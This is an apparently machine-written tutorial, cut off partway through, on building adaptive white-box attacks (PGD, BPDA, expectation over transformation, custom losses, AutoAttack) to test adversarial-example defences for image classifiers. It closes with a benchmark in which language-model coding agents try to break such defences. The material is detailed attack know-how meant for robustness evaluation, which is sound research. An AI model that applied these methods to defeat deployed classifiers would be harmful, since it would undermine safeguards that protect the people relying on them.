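# Adaptive white-box attacks on image-classifier defences: random restarts, averaged gradients and attack-success curves

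## What the defence claims and what the attacker knows

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. A defence is a change to the classifier, its training or the way it prepares its input, meant to keep the label right on such pictures. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gathered 211 distinct defences with public code and counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Researchers test a defence by attacking it, so a weak attack can make an ineffective defence appear to work.

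### Scores, gradients and budgets

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1. The network turns the list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so a negative margin means the label is wrong.

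The loss $L(x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the network does on image $x$ with true label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is near zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each variable changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to raise it.

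"Slightly" needs a measure. Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the difference between the changed image and the original. Two norms dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single number, however many others change. The perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$), is the largest norm the attacker's change may have. A common budget is 8/255 (about 0.031) in L-infinity, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, so a stored value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. An image in the CIFAR-10 dataset, which holds photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by the full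 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, so a budget can only be interpreted if its norm is stated.

Papers also use different units. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the same CIFAR-10 budget as $\epsilon = 8$, while *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalises its L2 figures by the number of pixels.

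Neither norm is a good model of what people see or what real attackers do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede this but defend the norms because a precise budget makes a claim falsifiable. They also think a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

### Two kinds of attack

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack for a fixed budget. In the notation of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, its L-infinity form repeats one update:

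$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, and $x_0$ is a random point inside the budget. $B$ is the set of all images within $\epsilon$ of the original. $\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The step size is $\alpha$. $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge, and implementations also keep every value in the valid range for an image. The method increases the loss, but it is called gradient descent because it descends the negative of the loss.

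With a budget of 8, the random start might move the stored value of 120 to 117. If raising this value keeps raising the loss, steps of 2 take it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would reach 129, so the projection returns it to 128, where it stays. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven such steps and used twenty for their hardest test. The attacker uses the sign of the gradient because an L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so the steepest rise in the loss comes from moving every value by a full step. For an L2 budget, the attacker instead uses the gradient divided by its L2 length.

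PGD fixes the budget and maximises the loss. The other family of attacks looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The best-known member is the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose objective Tramèr and colleagues write as

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) - \lambda \|x' - x\|_p,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of distance, and a binary search over $\lambda$ finds the nearest image that still fools the classifier. PGD gives a yes or no for each image at one budget. A smallest-change attack gives a distance for each image, and an image that falls at distance 0.4 counts as a success at every budget of 0.4 or more.

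Either kind of attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. A successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so targeted success is the stronger result for an attacker, and resistance to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim for a defender.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. The two add up to 100% only when the classifier makes no mistakes on clean images or the attack succeeds on every initially correct image.

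The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labels 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Out of 1,000 images, 873 start out right and 458 stay right, so the attack has produced 415 new errors. Its success rate is 415/873, or 47.5%. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives 54.2%, which credits the attacker with 127 images that the network got wrong unaided. If images that start out wrong stay wrong, then

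$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

Two defences from CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference, show how much reported accuracy can depend on which images are counted. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, tested only images that their classifier already got right, so their tables start from 100% although its real clean accuracy was 76%. They report 98.0% accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, counted all images and report 76.2% accuracy on clean images and 75.2% against their weaker set of white-box attacks. The denoiser therefore kept about 98.7% of its clean accuracy. The attacks differ, so this does not rank the defences, but nearly all of the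 gap between 98.0% and 75.2% comes from which images were counted.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The budget sets the capabilities. For knowledge, Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography. Under this rule, designers assume that the adversary knows how the system works, and they rest its security on a small secret that the defender can replace. A white-box attacker therefore knows the architecture, the weights and the complete defence. The threat model should not limit the attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues reject caps below several thousand attack steps because, they argue, a defence that takes ten times as long to break is no more robust.

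Some defences draw random numbers each time they classify an image. The attacker knows the distribution of those numbers, because it is in the code and the code is public by Kerckhoffs' principle. The attacker does not know the draw, which has not happened yet when they prepare the image. Carlini and colleagues consider a secret legitimate if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system, and the draw meets both conditions. They contrast such a secret with a single fixed random vector added to the network's output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Because the attacker knows the distribution, they can run their own copy of the defence on as many draws as they like and follow the average gradient, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

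In papers, "white-box" does not always refer to this attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish a perfect-knowledge attacker from a zero-knowledge one, who attacks the plain classifier without knowing that a defence is in place. One defence they tested adds an extra output class for adversarial images. Trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the defended network caught 98.5% of the images that a zero-knowledge attacker made. When they ran the same attack on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

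The two CVPR defences had faced only attackers unaware of the defence. Prakash and colleagues replace randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooth the image. Their attacker knows the classifier's weights but does not account for this processing. Liao and colleagues put a trained denoising network in front of the classifier, an approach that won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition. They acknowledge in a footnote that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks".

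Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated both tests with an attacker who knew about the defence. Accuracy fell to 0% for both defences within an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which is the smaller of the two budgets in the original denoiser paper. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so they ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Pixel deflection has a step without a usable gradient, so they used BPDA, which runs the real defence on the forward pass and a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass. Targeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time on the denoiser and 97% on pixel deflection, where they counted a success only if the classifier gave the target label nine times out of ten.

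Athalye and Carlini call security against an oblivious attacker "not useful", which seems right. Many older defences already provided this security, and anyone serious about fooling a system will consider that it might have a defence.

### Gradient masking

Even a fully informed attacker can fail because of gradient masking. PGD works only if the gradient shows which way the loss rises. Gradient masking makes a defence's gradients useless to an attacker, although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the way a defence is built, and they describe three forms.

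A defence has *shattered gradients* when its gradients are missing or wrong because it contains a non-differentiable operation or a numerical instability. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

*Stochastic gradients* come from randomness at test time. One defence randomly resizes and pads the image before classifying it. An attacker who computes the gradient for only one random size and padding may change the image in a way that does not fool the classifier under the next.

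*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very deep computation. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a generative model to move the image towards more probable images before it reaches the classifier. When unrolled, this process behaves like an extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large during backpropagation.

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, each under the threat model of its own paper.

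| Defence | Masking | Data and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
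| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST, L2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | 15% |

ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, so the rows are not a ranking. It is also slightly unfair to include the detector, since its authors said they had not intended it as a defence. The two defences that withstood the attacks both train the network on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either below the figure originally claimed.

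Adaptive attacks, which are built for a specific defence after its authors have fixed every detail, became normal practice, but this helped less than one might have hoped. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen newer defences they examined, even though nearly all had been tested with adaptive attacks by their own authors.

### One success refutes, one failure does not

An attacker can refute a robustness claim with one method that works, but a defender would have to show that no method works, including methods nobody has thought of, to establish it. The attack must stay within the stated threat model. If a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues do not count an adversarial example outside that limit as a break.

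The same asymmetry governs the numbers. Call an image vulnerable if some change within the budget, possibly no change at all, gives it a wrong label. True robust accuracy is the share of images that are not vulnerable. An attack finds some of the vulnerable images and misses others, and every miss goes into the score as a correct answer:

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{share of vulnerable images missed}.$$

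The last term is never negative, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Different attacks can give different bounds for the same network. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty. The gap was larger for defensive distillation, a training method that cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded on 100% of images.

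Random testing does not solve the problem, because a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion, as Carlini and colleagues point out. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness that holds against any later attack, but such proofs apply only to the images examined and often certify much less robustness than attacks suggest. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, reports only upper bounds, which it describes as typically much tighter than lower bounds. How tight they are depends on the attack, and a badly chosen step size or too few iterations can make a model look more robust than it is.

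Defense-GAN, at 55% in the table, is hard to judge. It uses a generative model to replace each image with a similar one that the model can produce, and Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial examples exist among the images it can produce. A perfect version of the defence would return those examples unchanged and score 0%. The real version finds its replacements imperfectly, which makes that attack fail, and a second attack by the same team, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. The experiment cannot establish whether a stronger attack would succeed on the other 55% of images.

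## Read the defence and write one objective to attack

Most of the work in an adaptive attack comes before the first gradient step. The attacker reads the defence, decides what would count as a failure of the whole system, and writes a loss that rises as an image gets closer to that failure. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences without new techniques. They attributed the weak original evaluations to method, since authors commonly reran an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. To show the alternative, they documented each of their attacks from their first reading of the defence paper, including their initial guesses and failed experiments.

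### From the code to a loss

The attacker starts by listing every component between the stored pixels and the returned label. These might include a denoiser, several networks, a rule that combines their outputs, and a test that rejects suspicious images. The attacker notes whether each component has a usable gradient and whether it uses random numbers. The code matters more than the theory here because the attack has to work against the actual implementation.

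Sometimes the list is nearly enough to break the defence. In 2018, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas proposed compressing each MNIST digit to its strongest frequency components and rebuilding it before classification. They reported over 75% accuracy against an attacker who could change 55 pixels, but they had generated their adversarial examples using the classifier without the compression step. Every operation in the compression is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier as one function. Their median adversarial example changed 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

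Next, the attacker reproduces the claimed accuracy with the original model and attack. Otherwise, a later success might only mean that the attacker's copy of the defence is faulty. For an adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the reported 80% accuracy under the original attack, then cut it to 30% with their own.

Unexpected results at this stage are worth investigating. In one of the thirteen evaluations, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a margin loss, although the two usually differ by a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues found in the code that this version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. When a network is confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy can be as small as 0.00001. While it stays that small, a thousand raw steps of size 0.01 move a pixel by at most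 0.0001, far less than a budget of 8/255.

The attacker then looks for the component that the robustness claim depends on. A 2019 classifier by Li and colleagues scores each class by adding four terms, and attacks on the sum had failed even with very large budgets. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms across classes and found that only one varied enough to affect the label. Running PGD on that term, with extra samples to reduce the effect of the classifier's randomness, lowered accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

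Finally, the attacker writes the loss. A useful approach is to express the condition for the defence's failure as an inequality and derive the loss from it. For an ordinary classifier, the condition is a negative margin. For a defence that can reject images, the label must be wrong and the image must also pass the rejection test. Tramèr and his co-authors call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimiser can maximise it without breaking the defence.

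A successful attack on a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues took its loss directly from the decision rule. Their network turns an image into a feature vector and returns the class whose fixed target vector is nearest. They tested it with a cross-entropy loss, using the negative distances as logits. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near -200, so the top class's softmax probability rounded to exactly 1 and the gradient vanished. Dividing the logits by a constant, an old remedy for this problem, only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to each wrong class's target vector in turn, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

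### Tune the simple attack first

The attacks in the 2020 study were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, so an elaborate defence does not necessarily need an elaborate attack. A simple attack is also easier to debug, because plain gradient descent on one loss can fail for only a few reasons and the attacker can check them. If an attack has four loss terms, the fault may be in any term, in their relative weights or in the code.

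Often the simple attack only needs better settings. In 2019, Pang and colleagues trained an ensemble to make diverse predictions and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Their PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. This is just enough to move a pixel value from the original to the edge of the budget, so the attack falls short if the random start moves the pixel in the opposite direction. This may be why, as Tramèr and colleagues noticed, PGD did worse in those tests than an otherwise identical attack that starts from the original image. When Tramèr's group tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. They then used repeated runs and a second kind of attack, which together brought accuracy to 0%.

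A simple loss can be worth trying first even if it is inconsistent. EMPIR, another ensemble, takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. The obvious loss is the cross-entropy of the three networks' average probabilities. It is inconsistent because the majority vote can differ from the class with the highest average probability. Tramèr and colleagues knew this but tried it first, and 100 steps of PGD cut accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. The original evaluation had found 13.5% accuracy at 0.1, a budget about three times as large.

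### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

Some components have no usable gradient, and for these the attacker can use BPDA, the backward pass differentiable approximation that Athalye and colleagues introduced. Take a defence that cleans the image with a preprocessor $g$ and passes the result $u = g(x)$ to an ordinary classifier $f$. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker wants is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^\top \, \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\big|_{u = g(x)},$$

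where $J_g(x)$ is the table of derivatives of every output of $g$ with respect to every input. The second factor is easy to compute, because the classifier is differentiable. The first is the obstacle. A denoiser is supposed to return nearly the image it received, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker replaces $J_g(x)$ with the derivative of the function that returns its input unchanged, which is the identity matrix. One iteration then goes as follows.

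1. Run the real preprocessor on the current image $x$ to get $u$.
2. Run the classifier on $u$ and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate from the loss as far as $u$.
4. Use this gradient as if it were the gradient at $x$.
5. Take an ordinary PGD step from $x$.

Suppose the preprocessor rounds each stored value to the nearest multiple of 16. A value of 115 becomes 112, and small changes to it have no effect, so the true derivative is zero. If the classifier's loss would rise with a larger value, BPDA moves 115 to 117, 119 and 121 in steps of 2. The rounded value stays at 112 for the first two steps and jumps to 128 on the third, so a perturbation of 6 changes the classifier's input by 16. The identity's derivative of 1 is wrong at almost every point, but it matches the average slope over a full rounding step. Because individual steps are inexact, BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack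 with true gradients.

The real preprocessor must stay in the forward pass. If the attacker replaces it there too, the result is an oblivious attack on the classifier alone. The gradient would then be taken at $x$, which the defended classifier never receives, and the attacker's loss could keep rising while the preprocessor removed the whole perturbation. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

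The stand-in can be a function other than the identity. With $l$ levels, digit $k$ of a thermometer encoding switches from 0 to 1 when the pixel value passes $k/l$. Athalye and his co-authors replaced each switch in the backward pass with a ramp, $\min(\max(x - k/l, 0), 1)$, which has a slope of 1 wherever the digit is on. Without adversarial training, a network with the encoding had kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 under an attack that the encoding's designers built for it. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget. With adversarial training, accuracy under BPDA was 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained the network against their own weak attack, so it did not learn to resist stronger attacks.

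Tramèr and colleagues warn against using BPDA on arbitrary non-differentiable functions and think it suits only functions that are already almost differentiable. It also does poorly on some defences that apply strong random transformations to the image. Before approximating $g$ by the identity, an attacker can check on a few images whether $g(x)$ is close to $x$.

### Two defences, two mistakes

In 2019, Verma and Swami proposed an ensemble of networks as a defence. Each class has a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and network $i$ learns to output digit $i$ of the correct class's codeword. The classifier returns the class whose codeword is nearest to the combined outputs. Ideally, an adversarial example that fools one network leaves enough of the others correct for the classifier to still choose the right class. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an L-infinity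 budget of 0.031.

Verma and Swami also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which cannot be right. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give them all the same label, which is correct for only 10% of a balanced test set with ten classes. Verma and Swami took the curve of accuracy against budget as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

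The cause was a numerically fragile chain of operations in the code. Each network's raw output $z$ went through a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, to squeeze it between 0 and 1. The program then took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy took another logarithm. At $z = 20$, for example, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds $\sigma(z)$ to exactly 1, so the computed slope $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$ is 0 and the network's gradient doesn't reach the attacker.

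Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss. These changes alone brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes for every image, using five random starting points per class, and kept any adversarial example that appeared during the 100 steps, even if a later step undid it. This brought accuracy below 5%. Most of the work was in finding the sigmoids and the logarithm, and the other steps are standard.

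The second mistake is harder to spot. It involves a defence that Yin, Kolouri and Rohde published in 2020, which Tramèr and his co-authors at first expected to hold. The defence adds one detector for each class. Detector $h_i$ gives high scores to images that really belong to class $i$, and adversarial training teaches it to give low scores to perturbed images of other classes. In one version, a normal classifier first chooses a label, and the defence rejects the image if the detector for that label gives it a score below a threshold.

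Yin and colleagues wrote an adaptive attack with two stages. While the classifier is right, the attack lowers the margin. Once the classifier is wrong, the attack raises $\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$, the highest score among all detectors except the true class's. But the defence uses only the detector for the predicted label. Suppose the classifier labels a cat as a truck, and the dog detector has the highest score among the wrong classes. The attack then keeps raising the dog score while the truck detector keeps rejecting the image.

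The remedy is to choose the wrong class $t$ in advance. With $z_i$ for the classifier's logits, the new objective is

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i & \text{while this difference is below } \kappa, \\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards,} \end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive number that keeps the classifier's error from being too fragile. Both stages now push towards the same class. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps for each wrong class and kept the best result. With thresholds that reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 30% to 11%.

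A second version of the defence has no separate classifier and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack again raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but this loss can grow without limit while the label stays the same. For example, if the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, adding 4 to every score raises the loss from 3 to 7 without changing the label. The new attack first raised the difference between the target class's score and the highest other score, then raised the target class's score itself. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, so the defence retained some robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training, the simpler method it extends.

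### Dummy classes that absorb the attack

An objective can also go wrong because the defence has changed what a label means. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined DUCAT, a 2024 training method that gives a network for $K$ classes $2K$ logits, so that each class $y$ has a dummy class $y + K$. DUCAT trains the network to classify clean images as $y$ and adversarial images as $y + K$. At test time, the defence converts any dummy label back into the real one, so an image classified as "dummy cat" counts as a cat.

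Standard attacks lower the true logit relative to the highest other logit, and the easiest logit to raise is the one the network has learned to raise on adversarial images. Suppose the true class has a logit of 3, its dummy partner 7 and the best other class 4. The usual margin is 3 - 7 = -4, which looks like a successful attack, but the defence returns the correct label. The condition for a real failure is

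$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0,$$

and in the example the left side is 7 - 4 = 3, so the attack has some way to go.

DAWA raises a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, one for the true class and one for its partner. The weight on the true class is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})}},$$

and the partner receives $1 - \alpha$, so the attack pushes harder against whichever of the two logits is larger. It also divides the logits by the gap between the top two, which reduces rounding errors in the gradient. With $c$ near 2, roughly the best setting for one of the networks, nearly all the weight in the example falls on the dummy class. A very large $c$ would turn the weighting into a hard switch and follow the failure condition most literally, but Yu and colleagues found that this works less well. A loss can have the right goal and still be awkward to climb.

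The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 cover three networks that combine dummy classes with different forms of adversarial training. Each figure is the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Base training method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | Targeted DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 88.81 | 62.71 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| MART | 80.65 | 57.81 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
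| Consistency training | 89.51 | 63.80 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |

AutoAttack, a widely used suite of standard attacks, took about 4,900 steps. On the first network, DAWA overtook it at the third step. A chart caption in the same paper gives slightly different values for that network (56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% and 26.42% under the two forms of DAWA), so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but both sets of numbers show a large one. The insight behind DAWA is modest, since listing the components between pixel and label would have revealed the step that converts dummy labels, and the corrected condition follows from that step.

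### How heavily to penalise a detector

When a defence has a detector, many attackers add a penalty for being detected to the usual loss. A badly chosen weight on this penalty can make the defence look stronger than it is. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their defence with such a penalty. The defence protects CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. It edits one layer so that an internal response $p(x)$ is small for clean images and large for adversarial ones. If the response reaches a threshold $\tau$, the defence slightly alters the image to repair it and then classifies the result.

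Their adaptive attack maximises

$$\text{CE}(f(x'), y) - \beta \max(p(x') - \tau,\ 0),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $f$ is the edited model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the response is below the threshold. Cross-entropy and the probe's response have unrelated scales, so nothing in the formula indicates a sensible $\beta$. Wang and colleagues tried four values with ten steps of PGD on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255.

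| Weight $\beta$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy with the defence | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |
| Robust accuracy of plain CLIP | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

The attack ignores the detector at $\beta = 0$. At $\beta = 1$ it puts so much weight on evading the detector that it causes fewer errors, as the second row confirms: even the undefended model withstands the attack slightly more often. An evaluation that used only $\beta = 1$ would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 7.5 percentage points, and one that used only $\beta = 0$ by at least 12.4.

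The 27.2% is probably also too high. The values of $\beta$ are a factor of ten apart, so a better one may lie between them, and different images may need different values. The attack also takes only ten steps. More importantly, the cross-entropy term uses the edited model's prediction on $x'$, but for a detected image the defence returns its prediction on the repaired version. An attack on the full defence would include the repair, perhaps with BPDA, since the repair changes each pixel by at most 4/255.

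An attacker can sometimes avoid the weight. The objective against Yin and colleagues' detectors attacks the classifier first and then the detector, so it has no weight to tune. Tramèr and colleagues also recommend making the image's internal representation match that of a real picture from another class. If the match is good, any statistic that a detector computes from the representation will look normal.

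### AutoAttack as a first test

Since 2020 many authors have reported accuracy under AutoAttack, which needs no settings from the user. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built it from four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy and a single start.
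- APGD with a targeted loss, run once for each of nine wrong classes. The loss is a difference of logits divided by their spread, so multiplying every logit by a constant does not affect it.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

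An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, because two attacks can have the same success rate but succeed on different images. If each breaks a different 30 of 100 images, robust accuracy is 70% under either attack alone and 40% under both. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring any set of attacks this way.

AutoAttack catches common failures. Its scaled loss still works when logits are extreme, its self-adjusting step size prevents one kind of tuning mistake, and Square Attack can succeed where gradients are masked. Passing AutoAttack is still weak evidence of robustness, because Croce and Hein fixed its objectives before the defence existed. Those objectives have no term for a detector and don't account for a dummy class, and the suite's standard scores can be misleading for randomised defences. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences in the 2020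 study by Tramèr and colleagues. On two of those four it succeeded only partly, while Tramèr and colleagues broke both completely.

They conclude, half in jest, that there is a "no-free-lunch-theorem" by which someone can build a defence that stops any given attack without being robust. DUCAT was nearly such a defence. The same reasoning applies to an adaptive attack once its target changes, so authors who adjust their defence after the evaluation need to design the attack again, much as a model needs fresh test data after its developers have tuned it on the old set.

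### How far software can do this work

Tramèr and his co-authors concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) challenged that conclusion with a program that searches for the best combination of reusable attack parts for each defence, though it can only use parts that somebody has already put in its library. Across 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten models and did about as well or slightly better on the rest.

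A language model that writes code has no such restriction. Carlini and colleagues made AutoAdvExBench from 75 implementations of defences to measure what these models can do. Real research code makes up 51 of them, and the other 24 were rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return adversarial versions of the images. It succeeds if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy, which is easier than breaking the defence completely.

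General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team built an agent that works through four tasks in order:

1. Write a forward pass that turns an image into class probabilities.
2. Make this forward pass differentiable.
3. Take a single gradient step, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend the single step to a full iterative attack.

The intermediate results show where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model on real code in the March 2025 version of the study, completed the first task for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Much of this drop came from ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Other failures came from misunderstanding the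 method, as when an agent wrapped a non-differentiable operation in a custom gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which is technically a gradient but useless for an attack. Giving the agent the paper as well as the code did not help.

In the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that their best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences, so an agent's success on tidy code is a poor guide to how it will do on research code.

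These scores are too old to describe current agents. The benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Evidence from attacks on language models suggests that agents have improved. In *Claudini* (2026), they designed white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods. The 2020 objection still applies to any fixed suite, but not to an agent that reads a defence and writes a new attack for it. The agent's results, like a person's, need to be checked to see whether the chosen loss matches the way the defence actually fails.

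## Run the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Once the attacker has a condition for the defence's failure, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack looks for the smallest change that meets it. For a classifier $C$, an image $x$ of $n$ numbers and a target class $t$, Carlini and Wagner start from a constrained problem:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

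Gradient descent cannot use the constraint on the label, because a label stays the same under small changes and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function $f$ that is zero or less exactly when the target class has the highest score, and they add $f$ to the squared distance with a weight $c$:

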